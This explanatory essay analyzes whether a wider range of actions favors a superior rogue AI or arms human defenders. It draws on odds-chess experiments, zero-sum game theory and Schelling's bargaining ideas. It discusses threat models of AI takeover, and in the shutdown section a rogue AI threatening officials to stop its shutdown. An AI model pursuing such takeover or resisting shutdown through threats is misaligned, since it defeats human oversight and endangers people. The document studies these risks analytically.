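# Does a wider range of possible actions favor the stronger side, or does it also arm the defenders?

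## The dispute and the chess games it began from

A rogue AI is an AI system acting outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend. Writers on AI risk have argued for years about what would happen if such a system planned much better than people and tried to take control from them. Many compare such a conflict to chess, where machines passed the best humans long ago and the better player nearly always wins.

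Chess has a fixed list of legal moves, though, while participants in a real-world conflict can do anything physically possible. The set of all actions open to a participant is its action space, and a contest with no agreed list of permitted actions is an open-ended contest. People disagree about how the larger action space affects the two sides' chances. The widening claim is that it increases the more skilled side's advantage, so a fight between humanity and a very capable AI would be even more lopsided than a game between an amateur and a chess engine. The arming claim is that it also gives the less skilled side effective new options, such as cutting the power to the opponent's computer, which the rules of chess don't allow. In the main example, the AI is the challenger, the side trying to overturn the present distribution of control, and humanity is the defender, the side trying to keep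 it.

### An amateur with an extra queen

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, once compared humanity fighting an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system at least as able as people at nearly everything) to an amateur trying to beat a chess grandmaster. He thought it was pointless to discuss the details of the fight, because nobody should expect to beat a superior opponent. In 2023 the blogger titotal took the comparison literally and played chess, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*

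The experiment used odds games, in which the stronger player starts with pieces missing. In a "queen odds" game, that player starts without a queen. Chess players have long used such handicaps to make games between unequal opponents worth playing.

Elo ratings rank chess players by their results against one another. A player rated D points below an opponent should score about 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)) of the available points, so a player rated 400 points lower should score roughly one point in eleven. Masters are rated around 2200, and Magnus Carlsen, the top human, was rated 2853. titotal estimated their own rating at about 1100 and the engine Stockfish 14's at 3549, which gives titotal one chance in 1.3 million in a normal game.

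With an extra queen, titotal won nine games out of ten against the engine by leaving nothing unprotected, avoiding clever tactics, and trading pieces whenever possible. On the usual beginner's count (pawn 1, knight and bishop 3, rook 5, queen 9), the human starts with 39 points against 30. Trading off all the bishops and knights makes the count 27 against 18, which raises the lead from 30% to 50% and leaves the engine fewer pieces to set traps with.

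With two extra bishops, titotal got about even results, though the post describes only four games (loss, win, loss, win). With an extra rook, titotal needed some 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to get a win, a win rate of about 2%. They lost every game with an extra knight.

The rook result is surprising because a rook normally counts for only one point less than two bishops. titotal's explanation is that the rook starts the game shut in a corner, and by the time it gets out, Stockfish has already eroded the lead. On this account, an advantage is worth much less than its face value if its owner cannot use it early. The values that grandmaster Larry Kaufman gives in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, a forum thread of December 2025, fit this well. In the starting position, he values a queen at 8, a rook at 4 and a bishop at 3.5, so two bishops are worth 7, nearly as much as a queen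 and far more than a rook.

From this, titotal concluded more generally that once the imbalance in resources is large enough, the task becomes "just too damn difficult, no matter how high the intelligence". If Miles's reasoning were sound, it would also have shown that Stockfish must beat an amateur at queen odds, but Stockfish did not.

### An engine that plays for mistakes

Stockfish was the wrong opponent because it looks for the move that does best against the best possible reply. That rule works very well when material is level, but when the engine is a queen down, every move loses against the best reply, and it can only choose among ways to lose slowly. It will pass up a trap that a strong player would see through, even when its opponent is rated 1100 and would fall for it. One commenter on the LessWrong forum post *When do brains beat brawn in chess* had noticed the same habit in endgames,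 where Stockfish's king often runs away from the coming checkmate to delay it as long as possible, and so takes no part in the defense.

*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, an article on Lichess, the free chess server where most of these games take place, explains the point with rock-paper-scissors. Nobody can exploit a player who picks each option at random with equal probability, but that player also gains nothing from a weak opponent. Against someone who plays rock half the time and splits the rest evenly, always playing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, but an opponent who notices can easily beat it.

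Commenters on LessWrong noticed early that this undercut the experiment. Some pointed out that chess engines get almost no training in positions with a queen missing. Others proposed building an engine that would learn from human games which mistakes people make. Volunteers at Leela Chess Zero, an open-source neural-network engine, then built one called LeelaQueenOdds, which starts without its queen. Anyone can play against it on Lichess.

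Kaufman, who runs the bots on his home computers, and fellow developer Kolby Mcgowan describe the training in Kaufman's thread. The network repeatedly plays a piece down, always on the same side, against a second network that imitates human players. A typical training set contains between 100,000 and 500,000 games. During actual play, the search also keeps its model of the opponent at a weak, human level, so that it continues to look for moves that people tend to miss. Because the training addresses both unfamiliar positions and human error, it does not show which of them had held Stockfish back more.

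Results have changed greatly. LeelaQueenOdds had played 697,911 games by December 2025. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimated that a human needs to be close to international master strength to break even against it in blitz, where each player has a few minutes. International master is the title one step below grandmaster and usually goes with a rating of about 2400. Even grandmasters can struggle. Nikita Petrov, whose blitz rating on Lichess is 2900 (ratings there generally run higher than official ones), had 21 wins, 15 draws and 79 losses with an extra queen when Kaufman counted his games in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*.

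Humans do worse when the engine's handicap is smaller. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best fast players alive, drew a match of bullet games (about a minute each) against Leela at queen odds. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that he then lost at blitz by 14 to 2 with an extra knight and by 9.5 to 4.5 with an extra rook. titotal had cited a grandmaster who scored 80% at knight odds against Komodo, an older engine. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that Leela won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2 against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, who also had an extra knight and got fifteen minutes a game.

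*Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) reports the newest results, from a prize contest in which Leela played without its queen and the human played without a knight. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games against Leela at a time control of three minutes plus one second per move. Only one player, the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong, finished ahead of Leela, winning 20 to 14.

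Online results like these probably overstate the machine's strength somewhat. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of games at many different handicaps, suggests that people who start winning get bored and move to harder odds, while people who keep losing stay. It also suggests that humans copy Leela's quick pace and play worse as a result. The Jerusalem event is a better test because players had 90 minutes each, sat at real boards and competed for money. With an extra rook, players rated 2166 on average still won only 5 of 31 games, drew 8 and lost 18. Nobody won with a move accuracy below 97%, as measured by Lichess.

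But extra time helps the humans a great deal. At rook odds, Leela performed about 600 Elo points worse in those long games than in blitz. Kaufman, who is 78, says that with an extra queen he generally loses at blitz and generally wins at slower speeds.

A big enough handicap still beats the engine. A commenter on the LeelaPieceOdds data who had played perhaps fifteen normal games of chess beat Leela when it started without its bishops and knights. It took them about nine tries, including one stalemate. So titotal was right that some imbalance is always enough in chess, but badly wrong about how much. Once the engine had been trained to play at a handicap, an extra queen went from being plenty for a casual player to being barely enough for a master. A safe margin estimated from an opponent that wasn't trained for the contest will probably be too low.

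### What titotal conceded

titotal never offered the queen as a measure of anything outside chess. The equivalent in a war with an AGI would have to be far more than 30% more people, the post says, because human generals have won battles while vastly outnumbered. It goes on to list what the world has and chess lacks, including secret information, betrayal and "way more possible strategies", and grants that all of it favors the more intelligent party. That is the widening claim, coming from someone who is arguing against its usual moral.

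But if people caught a rogue AI early, titotal argues, the imbalance in means could be ridiculously in their favor, because they would have all the world's militaries and the AI would still rely on humans for its electricity and servers. "It's somewhat hard to outthink a missile headed for your server farm", titotal writes.

titotal counts the missile as a matter of brute force. It is that, but it is also a kind of action that chess leaves out. An extra queen makes a player stronger within the game, while a missile removes the opponent's ability to play at all. So the same few lines contain the arming claim too. titotal does not try to work out which of the two effects is larger, and the chess games can't say, because nobody in them had a missile.

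### Skill and resources

Arguments on this subject often refer to "the more capable side", which can mean the side with more skill or the side with more resources. Skill is the ability to find and carry out good actions with given means. Resources are the means a side starts with, such as material, people, territory, money and computing power. Odds chess separates the two, since a player's rating measures skill and the pieces they start with are their resources. The main example assumes that the AI has more skill and that humanity, at first, has more resources. The claim "a larger action space favors the more capable side" therefore predicts an AI victory if "capable" means skilled, and a human victory if it means having more resources.

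How much a material advantage helps depends on the skill of the player who has it. titotal quotes Kaufman's estimates of how many rating points an extra knight makes up for: about 1,000 when the weaker player is around international master strength, about 600 for a player rated 1800, and perhaps 50 for an average eight-year-old, who will soon blunder a piece back. This is why titotal's father could win without his queen when titotal was a child, while Stockfish could not when titotal was an adult. The value of humanity's lead in resources likewise depends on what people can do with it.

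Several replies on LessWrong challenge this point. One objects that an AI would face "a collection of exploitable agents" rather than a single player, and that legal ownership of resources is a poor guide to who can use them. If half the missiles' owners do not believe there is a threat, or unknowingly work for the other side, counting missiles overstates humanity's strength. Another reply says that a strong enough intelligence will either acquire the resource advantage or do much more with less. The words "at first" allow for that possibility.

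Some advantages are hard to classify as either resources or skill. A commenter points out that chess is turn-based, so a fast machine has to wait for its opponent, whereas in real time it might make a thousand moves for every human one. That speed comes from computing power, which is a resource, but in the contest it looks just like skill.

### The two claims, step by step

The widening claim runs as follows.

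1. A side profits from greater skill by finding good actions that the other side misses.
2. In a very small action space both sides find the best actions, so greater skill brings no profit.
3. As the action space grows, so does the number of good actions that only the more skilled side finds.
4. The action space of the physical world is far larger than that of any board game.
5. Therefore skill gives a greater advantage in an open-ended contest than in any board game.

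Three commenters under *When do brains beat brawn in chess* argue that a wider range of possible actions favors the more intelligent side. One points out that a child can draw at tic-tac-toe against any AI, even AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. This commenter argues that intelligence can matter more in chess, and vastly more in the physical universe. Another writes that "in larger and more open games the advantage of intelligence increases", because there is more to gain from exploring the possible moves well. A third thinks that life is so far beyond human ability that even a small edge in intelligence would probably be decisive.

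Matt Clancy puts the idea more tentatively in a reply to *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post observes that chess engines beat humans by controlling the center, guarding the king and attacking weaknesses as people do, only more consistently, rather than by finding secret shortcuts. Clancy wonders whether chess has too little room for radically new ideas, and suggests looking at Go, which has a much larger space of strategies. If machines turned out to have found more there that humans had missed, that would support the widening claim.

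Odds chess also gives a hint that a wider range of options favors the stronger side. The person who beat Leela when it played without its bishops and knights thought that the engine had too few moves left to avoid every trade, and that superhuman search helps more when there are more moves to search. titotal's policy of trading everything off also left fewer possible moves. But each trade increased the human's proportional lead in material too, so the games do not show how much of the benefit came from having fewer options.

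The best-known defenders of the claim's practical conclusion are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a chapter called "We'd Lose". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reports that they compare humanity's position to that of cavalry from 1825 facing a modern military. The book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 6*, calls trying to counter or contain a superintelligent AI "a dicey affair". The cavalry comparison mixes the two kinds of advantage, because a modern army has both knowledge that the cavalry lacks and guns that are already made. A new AI would still have to build what it knows how to make, and the book addresses the objection that this might take a long time.

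The arming claim has different premises.

1. A larger action space adds actions for both sides.
2. Some of the added actions take little skill to find, and mainly need resources or authority to carry out.
3. Humanity starts with most of the resources and nearly all of the authority.
4. Some of these actions work even against an opponent who sees them coming.
5. Therefore a larger action space also gives the less skilled side effective new options.

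titotal's missile is the bluntest case. A subtler one comes from an exchange on LessWrong about Operation Bernhard, Nazi Germany's scheme to forge British banknotes. One commenter had looked at central banks and constitutions as a security engineer would and found them badly designed. They survive, this commenter thought, only because no inhuman opponent has ever set out to knock them over, and a more ruthless version of the forgery scheme could have wrecked the British economy. Another replied that half a minute's thought produces a defense: use tax and bank records to roll people's fortunes back a couple of years, then issue a more secure note. A society is not bound to its rules as a chess player is, and "the rules can be rewritten at any time when the need arises".

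The most common answer to the claim that a wider range of actions also arms the defenders is that they would never get to use their options. A reader of titotal's blog argues that detecting deceit is itself a contest of wits, and that a hostile AI won't reveal itself when it is weakest. If so, the defenders still have their options, but the value of those options depends on someone noticing the threat in time, a condition the four premises leave out.

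Two commenters doubt the widening claim. One compares acting in the world to forecasting the weather a year ahead, which chaos makes impossible for a genius and a fool alike. On this view, greater intelligence might help only on average over a long time, not in one struggle for control. The other notes that no amount of intelligence can deduce facts that are too well hidden, such as the positions of all the nuclear submarines.

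The two claims are compatible. Skill could matter more in the open world than in any board game while defenders also gained moves that work, and titotal appears to believe both. People disagree about whether the decisive added actions would be those that only a superb planner would find or those that anyone can think of but only the owner of the power station can carry out.

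## Adding options when both sides know all of them

Suppose both sides know every action open to either of them and play as well as possible. Neither can then win by thinking of something the other missed, so any shift in the odds comes from the new options themselves. Game theory has exact results for this case. They support no general rule that more options favor the stronger side or that they arm the defenders, because the effect depends on which options are added and what each side must give up to use them.

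### Zero-sum games and their value

In a zero-sum game, whatever one side gains the other side loses, so a single number describes each outcome. For example, suppose a challenger can attack a town at its north or south gate, and a defender can guard only one of them. The challenger gets 1 for reaching the unguarded gate and −1 for running into the guard.

Each side here needs to be unpredictable. If the defender always guarded the north gate, the challenger would always attack the south one. But if either side picks its gate by tossing a coin every night, the challenger averages 0, whatever the other side does. Game theorists call choosing at random with fixed probabilities a mixed strategy.

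In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved that every zero-sum game with a finite number of options has a balancing point like this. Morrison (2013), in *From Bocce to Positivity*, gives a short account of the theorem. Write the challenger's payoffs as a table A, with a row for each challenger option and a column for each defender option, and let p and q be the two sides' probabilities. Then

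max over p of min over q of pᵗAq = min over q of max over p of pᵗAq.

The left side is the highest average the challenger can guarantee against any reply. The right side is the lowest average the defender can hold the challenger to. The theorem shows that these are the same number, which is the value of the game. A positive value means the game favors the challenger, and a negative value means it favors the defender. Cosson and Massoulié (2026) explain in *The value of random zero-sum games* that the value stays the same even if one side has to announce its probabilities in advance, so long as its actual choice stays secret.

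### A new option never hurts its owner

Suppose the challenger has a mix that guarantees an average of v, and then gets a new option. The challenger can ignore it and keep playing the old mix, which still guarantees v because the defender has the same replies as before. The new value is therefore v or higher. By the same argument, a new option for the defender lowers the value or leaves it unchanged.

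This holds even if the new option is terrible and the opponent knows about it. In a zero-sum game, the opponent was already doing the most harmful thing it could, so learning about the option gives it no reason to do anything more harmful.

By the same reasoning, restricting a player's options never helps that player. *On semi-restricted Rock, Paper, Scissors* (2024) analyzes a match of 3n rounds in which one player must use each of the three moves exactly n times, while the other chooses freely. The opponent can count which moves remain and always knows the last one. Numerical evidence suggests that the restricted player loses about 1.46√n points on average, even with the best possible play. That is about 15 points in a match of 300 rounds, a real but fairly small disadvantage.

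If both sides get new options, the two sets push the value of the game in opposite directions, and no theorem establishes which push is stronger. To tell who benefits, we need to know something about the actions, not just that the real world allows far more of them than chess does.

### One new option for each side

Two additions to the gate game can show both effects. First, the challenger acquires a battering ram for use at the north gate. An attack with the ram wins the challenger 1 if the gate is unguarded, as an ordinary attack would, but results in a draw (0) if the gate is guarded. The defender can then respond with a patrol outside the walls, which holds an ordinary attack at either gate to a draw and captures the ram if the challenger uses it. The defender loses c, a number between 0 and 1, by sending out the patrol, and the challenger gains c because the game is zero-sum.

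| Challenger's payoff | Defender guards the south gate | Defender guards the north gate | Defender sends out the patrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack, north gate | 1 | −1 | c |
| Ordinary attack, south gate | −1 | 1 | c |
| Attack with the ram, north gate | 1 | 0 | c − 1 |

With neither the ram nor the patrol, the value is 0. With the ram alone, the challenger no longer needs an ordinary attack on the north gate, since the ram always does at least as well. The challenger's best mix is to use the ram two times in three and attack the south gate otherwise. This earns 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 if the defender guards the south gate and 0 + 1/3 = 1/3 if the defender guards the north gate. The defender can hold the challenger to 1/3 by guarding the north gate two times in three, so the ram raises the value from 0 to 1/3.

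Once the patrol is added, the defender can choose each of the three columns a third of the time, and every challenger option then yields c/3. The challenger can guarantee c/3 by using the ram with probability 2c/3, an ordinary attack on the north gate with probability (1 − c)/2, and an attack on the south gate the rest of the time. So the value of the game is c/3.

The patrol restores the balance completely if the defender loses nothing by using it, and not at all if the defender loses 1 with each use. When each use loses the defender 0.3, the value is 0.1, so the defender has recovered most of what it lost to the ram. All of the remaining loss comes from using the patrol, which goes out a third of the time and loses the defender c each time. Even when a countermeasure works perfectly, how far it restores the balance depends on how much the defender loses by using it. Cutting the power to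 a region, for example, might stop a rogue AI and still be ruinous for the people who live there.

The ram becomes rare once the patrol exists. At a cost of 0.3, the challenger uses it one time in five, down from two in three. The defender still has to send out the patrol just as often, because otherwise the challenger would bring the ram back. The rarity of an attack is therefore poor evidence that the defense against it is a waste. Without the ram, the patrol would have no value, because the defender would be paying c for a draw that a coin toss already provides.

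A countermeasure can also do more than restore the balance. Suppose the patrol also catches smugglers along the way, giving the defender a net gain of 0.2 each time it goes out. The defender should then send it out every night, and the challenger's best possible payoff is −0.2. Each side has again gained one option, but now the defender is ahead.

A very powerful option may also be worth less than it looks. In *A new result in game theory*, Roberts changes rock-paper-scissors so that one player receives a bonus whenever both play paper. The game's value to that player is a ninth of the bonus for bonuses up to 3, and stays at 1/3 for larger ones because the opponent stops playing paper. The same limit applies to any weapon that its target can avoid without giving up much.

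### Games with random payoffs

Small examples that favor either side are easy to build. Mathematicians have also asked what happens in a typical game, where the payoffs are all random.

Cover (1966), in *The Probability That a Random Game Is Unfair*, worked out how often such a game favors the side with more options. Let the challenger have m options and the defender n, and let the payoffs be independent and as likely to favor one side as the other. The chance that the value is positive is then the chance of at most m − 1 heads in n + m − 1 tosses of a fair coin:

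P(value > 0) = P(Binomial(n + m − 1, 1/2) ≤ m − 1).

When m and n are equal, this gives exactly 1/2, as it should. (Cosson and Massoulié print "at most m", which must be a slip, since it would favor one side in a symmetric game.)

A side with 12 options against 10 has the advantage in about 67% of games. With the same 20% lead, the share rises to about 91% at 120 options against 100, and the advantage is practically certain at 1,200 against 1,000. Morrison finds that when a side has half as many options as its opponent, its chances fall from about 9% at 5 against 10 to 3% at 10 against 20.

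A single extra option, however, matters less as the number of options on both sides grows. With two options against one, the side with more options has the advantage 75% of the time. With 101 against 100, it has the advantage only 53% of the time. If real conflicts were like random games, adding one missile when many actions are already possible would change almost nothing. This is a reason to doubt the comparison, because people design missiles to work against many different opponents and plans.

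Morrison gives a simple version of the proof, which works by counting. In a game with two options on each side, there are 16 ways to keep or reverse the signs of each row and each column. Since gains and losses are equally likely, the 16 resulting versions of the game are also equally likely, so we only need to count how many favor the challenger. The challenger's weights on the two options can be plotted as a point in the plane. Four lines through the origin cut the plane into 8 sectors. Two are the axes, where one of the weights changes sign, and the other two are where the average payoff against one of the defender's options changes sign. For each sector, exactly one set of reversals makes both weights and both average payoffs positive, which gives the challenger a winning mix. So 8 of the 16 versions favor the challenger.

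If the challenger has a third option, the plane becomes three-dimensional space, and five planes cut it into 22 regions. There are now 32 sets of reversals, so the challenger's chance rises to 22/32, or about 69%. The general formula uses a nineteenth-century result by Ludwig Schläfli, who counted the regions in any number of dimensions.

### How large the advantage is

Cover's formula shows which side has the advantage but not how large it is. Cosson and Massoulié studied its size when the payoffs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If the larger side has m options and the smaller side n, with m at most twice n, the larger side's expected margin is of order (√m − √n)/n. If the larger side always has 20% more options, this margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so multiplying both sides' options by a hundred makes it roughly ten times smaller.

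As the number of options grows, the value of a random game more reliably favors the side with more options, but by a smaller margin. It becomes more reliable because chance shifts the value by an amount of order 1/n, while the lead in options shifts it by an amount of order 1/√n, which shrinks more slowly. In a game with thousands of options, a side with 20% more options than its opponent is almost sure to be favored, though the value is almost zero.

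Once the larger side has more than twice as many options as the smaller side, adding more helps it little. Its margin can grow at most in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of m, its number of options. The smaller side can always protect itself by using all n of its options equally often. Each opposing option then earns only the average of n random payoffs, which is close to zero. The larger side can choose the option with the highest average, but the highest of 200,000 averages is only about one and a half times the highest of 200.

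*The Value of a Random Game* (Faris and Maier, 1987) compared a player who picks at random, giving every option an equal chance, with one who plays the optimal mix. Faris and Maier found that the law of averages limits the random player's loss, but that the optimal player typically loses considerably less. They called this difference "the advantage of rationality over randomness". Their simulations suggested that the value of a game with n options on each side is typically of order 1/n, which Cosson and Massoulié proved nearly forty years later. By comparison, the random player's loss against a perfect opponent is of order √(log n/n).

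With 100 options on each side, the random player loses about 0.25 per game, and the value of the game is typically about 0.01 in favor of one side or the other. With 10,000 options, the loss is about 0.04 and the value about 0.0001. The unskilled player's loss therefore becomes much smaller in absolute terms, although it grows relative to the value of the game. On these assumptions, a larger action space makes skill matter less, which is the opposite of the widening claim.

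A predictable player does much worse. Someone who always uses the same arbitrary option loses about 2.5 per game against an opponent with 100 replies, and about 3.9 against one with 10,000, because the opponent picks the best reply. In small games a single fixed choice can be optimal. Cover quotes the formula m!n!/(m + n − 1)! for how often each side has such a choice, where m and n are the numbers of options on the two sides. This happens in two games in three when both sides have two options, but in only about one in 9,000 when both have ten. A defender with one published plan for every emergency could therefore nearly always do better by varying its response.

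Much of a large action space also goes unused. According to *Aspects of a phase transition in high-dimensional random geometry* (2021), each player in a large random game has many options "they should never touch". Faris and Maier found that optimal players drop about half of their options, and Jonasson proved in *On the Optimal Strategy in a Random Game* (2004) that this is the average. Even when one side has more options, both sides mix the same number in optimal play. With 1,000 options against 100, each side uses about 91. The smaller side therefore needs nearly all of its options, while the larger side can select the ones that suit the particular game and leave about 909 unused.

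### When a few outcomes dwarf the rest

Several of these results depend on extreme payoffs being very rare, as they are under the normal curve. Roberts, in *Nash equilibria of Cauchy-random zero-sum and coordination matrix games* (2006), instead used the Cauchy distribution, which looks like a normal curve in the middle but has much heavier tails. Half of the payoffs lie between −1 and 1, but about one in 160 is above 100 or below −100.

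Cover's probabilities don't change at all, since they need only symmetry, so 120 options still beat 100 about 91% of the time. But the margin no longer shrinks. In large games it settles at

tan(π/2 · (m − n)/(m + n)).

A 20% lead is worth about 0.14 no matter how large the game gets. Having twice as many options is worth about 0.58, and having ten times as many is worth about 3.4.

The reason is that the smaller side can no longer make itself safe by spreading its choices evenly and so averaging their payoffs. The average of 100 independent payoffs from a normal curve varies only a tenth as much as a single payoff, but with Cauchy payoffs the average varies as much as a single one, because one enormous payoff can dominate the sum.

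Heavy tails are very bad for a player who picks at random. Against a perfect opponent with 100 options, their typical loss rises from about 0.25 to about 46, and it keeps growing in proportion to the number of opposing options. An optimal player with as many options as the opponent would still break even on average. Heavy tails therefore reverse the earlier result, and skill matters more as the action space grows, as the widening claim predicts.

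A fight over control of the world probably has some outcomes that matter far more than all the others, such as the loss of a power grid or of every copy of the AI. This is a reason to take the heavy-tailed case seriously, and it makes the reassuring results for normal payoffs hard to rely on. But the enormous payoffs are as likely to favor one side as the other.

Both versions assume independent payoffs, but real payoffs are correlated. Ten ways of bribing the same guard will mostly succeed or fail together, so having all ten is little better than having one. In Colonel Blotto, a game about dividing troops among several battlefields, many options differ by a single soldier and have almost the same results, so counting options is little help in understanding such games.

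The dependence can also favor the defender. If a single defender option wins against everything the challenger can do, the game favors the defender, however many options the challenger has. In a random game, a given defender option has only a 1 in 4,096 chance of beating all of 12 challenger options. A well-chosen emergency measure doesn't depend on such luck, because its designers can target something that all the challenger's plans need, such as electricity. This is the theory's strongest case for the claim that a wider range of actions arms the defenders, and it requires an option that works against all the challenger's options and has consequences the defender can bear.

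Cosson and Massoulié point to a similar gap between random games and real ones in computer science. One can treat choosing an algorithm as a game against an opponent who picks the hardest input. In a typical random game, mixing is far better than any single choice. Yet most computer scientists expect that, for a large class of problems, a fixed algorithm can quickly solve whatever a randomized one can. If they are right, the payoff tables for those problems must have a lot of structure that random tables lack.

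The other assumption, perfect play, leaves out most of what people mean by skill. Every player in these games, even the one who picks at random, knows all the options and has enough time to calculate. The games therefore exclude unawareness, which means overlooking an option altogether.

### When an extra option hurts its owner

The proof that a new option never hurts the side that gains it works only for zero-sum games. In many conflicts, both sides want to avoid certain outcomes, such as a ruinous war, and an extra option can then leave the side that has it worse off.

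The economist Thomas Schelling became known for studying cases like this. *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* discusses his idea that a negotiator can gain power over an opponent by giving up some of their own freedom, because "freedom may be freedom to capitulate". For example, an army that burns the bridges behind it can no longer retreat. An enemy who sees this knows that the army will fight, and may decide not to attack.

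Schelling's point depends on conflict and common interest being present at once. In the preface to the 1980 edition of *The Strategy of Conflict*, he describes a scholar who had spent a career on class struggle, nuclear strategy and arms control. The scholar knew that conflict and common interest could coexist, but had always thought they were separable. After reading the book, he told Schelling he had never realized that a conflict could be non-zero-sum throughout.

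The secret ballot shows how the ability to give in can be a weakness. *Soft Coercion and the Secret Ballot*, a post on the technology policy blog Freedom to Tinker, explains that voters who cannot prove how they voted can safely lie to anyone who threatens them. A receipt would give them the added option of proving their vote, but a thug could then demand to see it and threaten to beat them if it showed the wrong name or if they refused to hand it over.

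Suppose a voter loses 1 by voting against their own wishes and 10 by being beaten. A thug gains 3 from getting the vote and loses 2, through trouble with the police, from beating the voter. Without receipts, the thug cannot tell who obeyed, so a threat gains nothing and the voter loses nothing. With receipts, a thug whose threats people believe can expect the voter to comply. The thug then gains 3 without beating anyone, and the voter is 1 worse off than if receipts did not exist.

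Ignoring the receipt doesn't help the voter here, as it would in a zero-sum game, where the opponent would already have been doing as much harm as it could. Without receipts, the thug left voters alone, because beating people at random would lower the thug's payoff by 2. A beating is the worst that can happen to the voter with or without receipts, but receipts make it profitable for the thug to threaten one.

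A conflict between an AI and humanity could easily have this structure, since a war that wrecked power stations and chip factories might hurt both. Suppose an official has the authority to call off the shutdown of a rogue AI. That authority is a liability, because the AI can threaten the official or the official's family. If nobody can call off the shutdown, and the AI knows it, the AI gains nothing by making the threat. The secret ballot protects voters in the same way, because everyone knows that voters have no receipt to show how they voted. But removing the authority also means that people can't stop a shutdown that began by mistake, and an AI that doesn't understand or believe that nobody can call off the shutdown might carry out its threat anyway.

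Some uses of force don't depend on the victim's choices. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling distinguishes brute force, which overcomes an opponent's strength, from the power to hurt, which works by changing what the opponent wants to do. The power to hurt is most useful when held in reserve, whereas "brute force succeeds when it is used". Threatening to destroy a data center can deter an AI only if the AI believes the threat, cares about the loss and is able to back down. Destroying the data center can stop the AI without any of these conditions, but only if no copies are running elsewhere.

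## Options that one side has not thought of

In the gate game, the defender knew about the ram before the challenger brought it out. The defenders of a real town might never have imagined one. People who say that the open world favors the smarter side usually worry about this. They expect a rogue AI to do something that nobody had thought of.

### Four meanings of "having an option"

When someone says that people have an option, they may mean that the action is physically possible, that people have thought of it, that they can carry it out in time, or that they are willing to accept its consequences. Often only some of these are true. An air conditioner was physically possible in the 11th century, but nobody had thought of one. Anyone can think of cutting the power to a data center, but they may not reach the switch in time, or may be unwilling to black out the hospital next door.

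The claim that a wider range of actions favors the stronger side rests mainly on that side thinking of options the other has missed. It doesn't assume that the skilled side has more soldiers or can bear losses more easily. The claim that a wider range also arms the defenders is mostly about means and losses. Two people can therefore agree on how many actions are possible and still misunderstand each other, because one is considering which actions each side has thought of and the other is considering which actions each side has the means to carry out.

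The separation isn't perfect, because a good planner also finds quicker and cheaper ways to do what everyone has already thought of. But an action must pass all four tests to be useful, and a brilliant idea that takes ten years to build fails one of them.

### Rich domains and the air conditioner

Yudkowsky defined terms for such surprises on Arbital, a website he used to explain ideas about AI safety. He calls a domain rich if it is so large and irregular that we cannot search it fully or rule out surprising strategies. An agent is cognitively uncontainable if we cannot foresee all the strategies it might use.

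Intelligence alone doesn't make an agent uncontainable. Tic-tac-toe on paper is such a small domain that even a perfect machine can only draw with a competent human. But every actual game takes place in the real world, and Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that the machine could do better than a draw if it could turn some of its transistors into a radio, get onto the internet and pay a bystander to punch the human in the face.

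Chess is an intermediate case. People who play worse than Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, know which moves it can legally make but can't always predict which one it will choose. If they could, they could play as well as it did. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) counts this as a kind of unawareness too, because chess players know all the moves but not all their consequences. An amateur who falls into one of Leela's traps has overlooked a consequence of legal moves. Defenders who have never heard of a ram don't know the option exists, so looking further ahead won't help them until they think of it.

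Yudkowsky also describes a stronger form, strong uncontainability, in which an agent can win by methods we wouldn't recognize as good even if we saw them. People in the 11th century might have cooled a house with water from the river, but a sketch of an air conditioner would have meant nothing to them. The companion article *strong uncontainability* adds that even an exact blueprint would not have helped until somebody explained how pressure relates to temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor. If a rogue AI were uncontainable in this way, the defenders could intercept its plan and see nothing wrong with it.

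The article gives reasons for and against expecting options that one side has not thought of. Human psychology is complicated, and the tricks people have already found for exploiting it were often surprising, so more probably remain. People have also wrongly believed before that they had discovered the true laws of nature. But we know some domains, such as chemistry, very well, and no agent, however clever, should be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary non-radioactive reagents. There is also weak evidence against faster-than-light travel, which would make it harder to explain why we see no sign of other civilizations.

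The air conditioner is a good example of an idea that people could not have recognized. The knowledge behind it took centuries of experiments, and building one takes copper tubing, a motor and a power supply. A modern engineer stranded in the 11th century would know what to build but would need many years to build it. The example therefore supports the widening claim about thinking of actions, but it is little evidence that a side could carry them out in time to win quickly.

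Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* proposes that we give every superintelligence at least a one-in-three chance of being cognitively uncontainable, unless its options are as limited as those of a machine that only answers whether mathematical statements are provable. The figure makes a vague claim more definite, but it isn't based on a calculation.

### Winning a chess game by any means

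The same article lists a dozen ways to win a chess game in the real world. The list illustrates how many options a clever agent has, but a novice facing a grandmaster could use many of them too.

| Way to win | Could the novice use it? |
|---|---|
| Choose a move that suits the opponent's psychological weaknesses | Hardly, since this takes skill at chess |
| Annoy the opponent | Yes |
| Cause a lapse of memory | Perhaps, with a lucky distraction |
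| Offer to lose future games on purpose | No, the grandmaster would win those anyway |
| Offer candy | Yes |
| Drug the opponent | Yes, at the risk of prison |
| Shoot the opponent | Yes, at the risk of a longer stay in prison |
| Move the pieces while the opponent looks away | Yes, but a grandmaster will probably notice |
| Bribe the referees | Yes, with enough money |
| Sabotage the cameras to frame the opponent for cheating | Only with technical skill, or money to hire it |
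| Turn circuits into a radio, reach the internet and build a smarter agent that remakes the world | No |
| Get whatever the victory was for in some other way | Often, for example by stealing the prize money |

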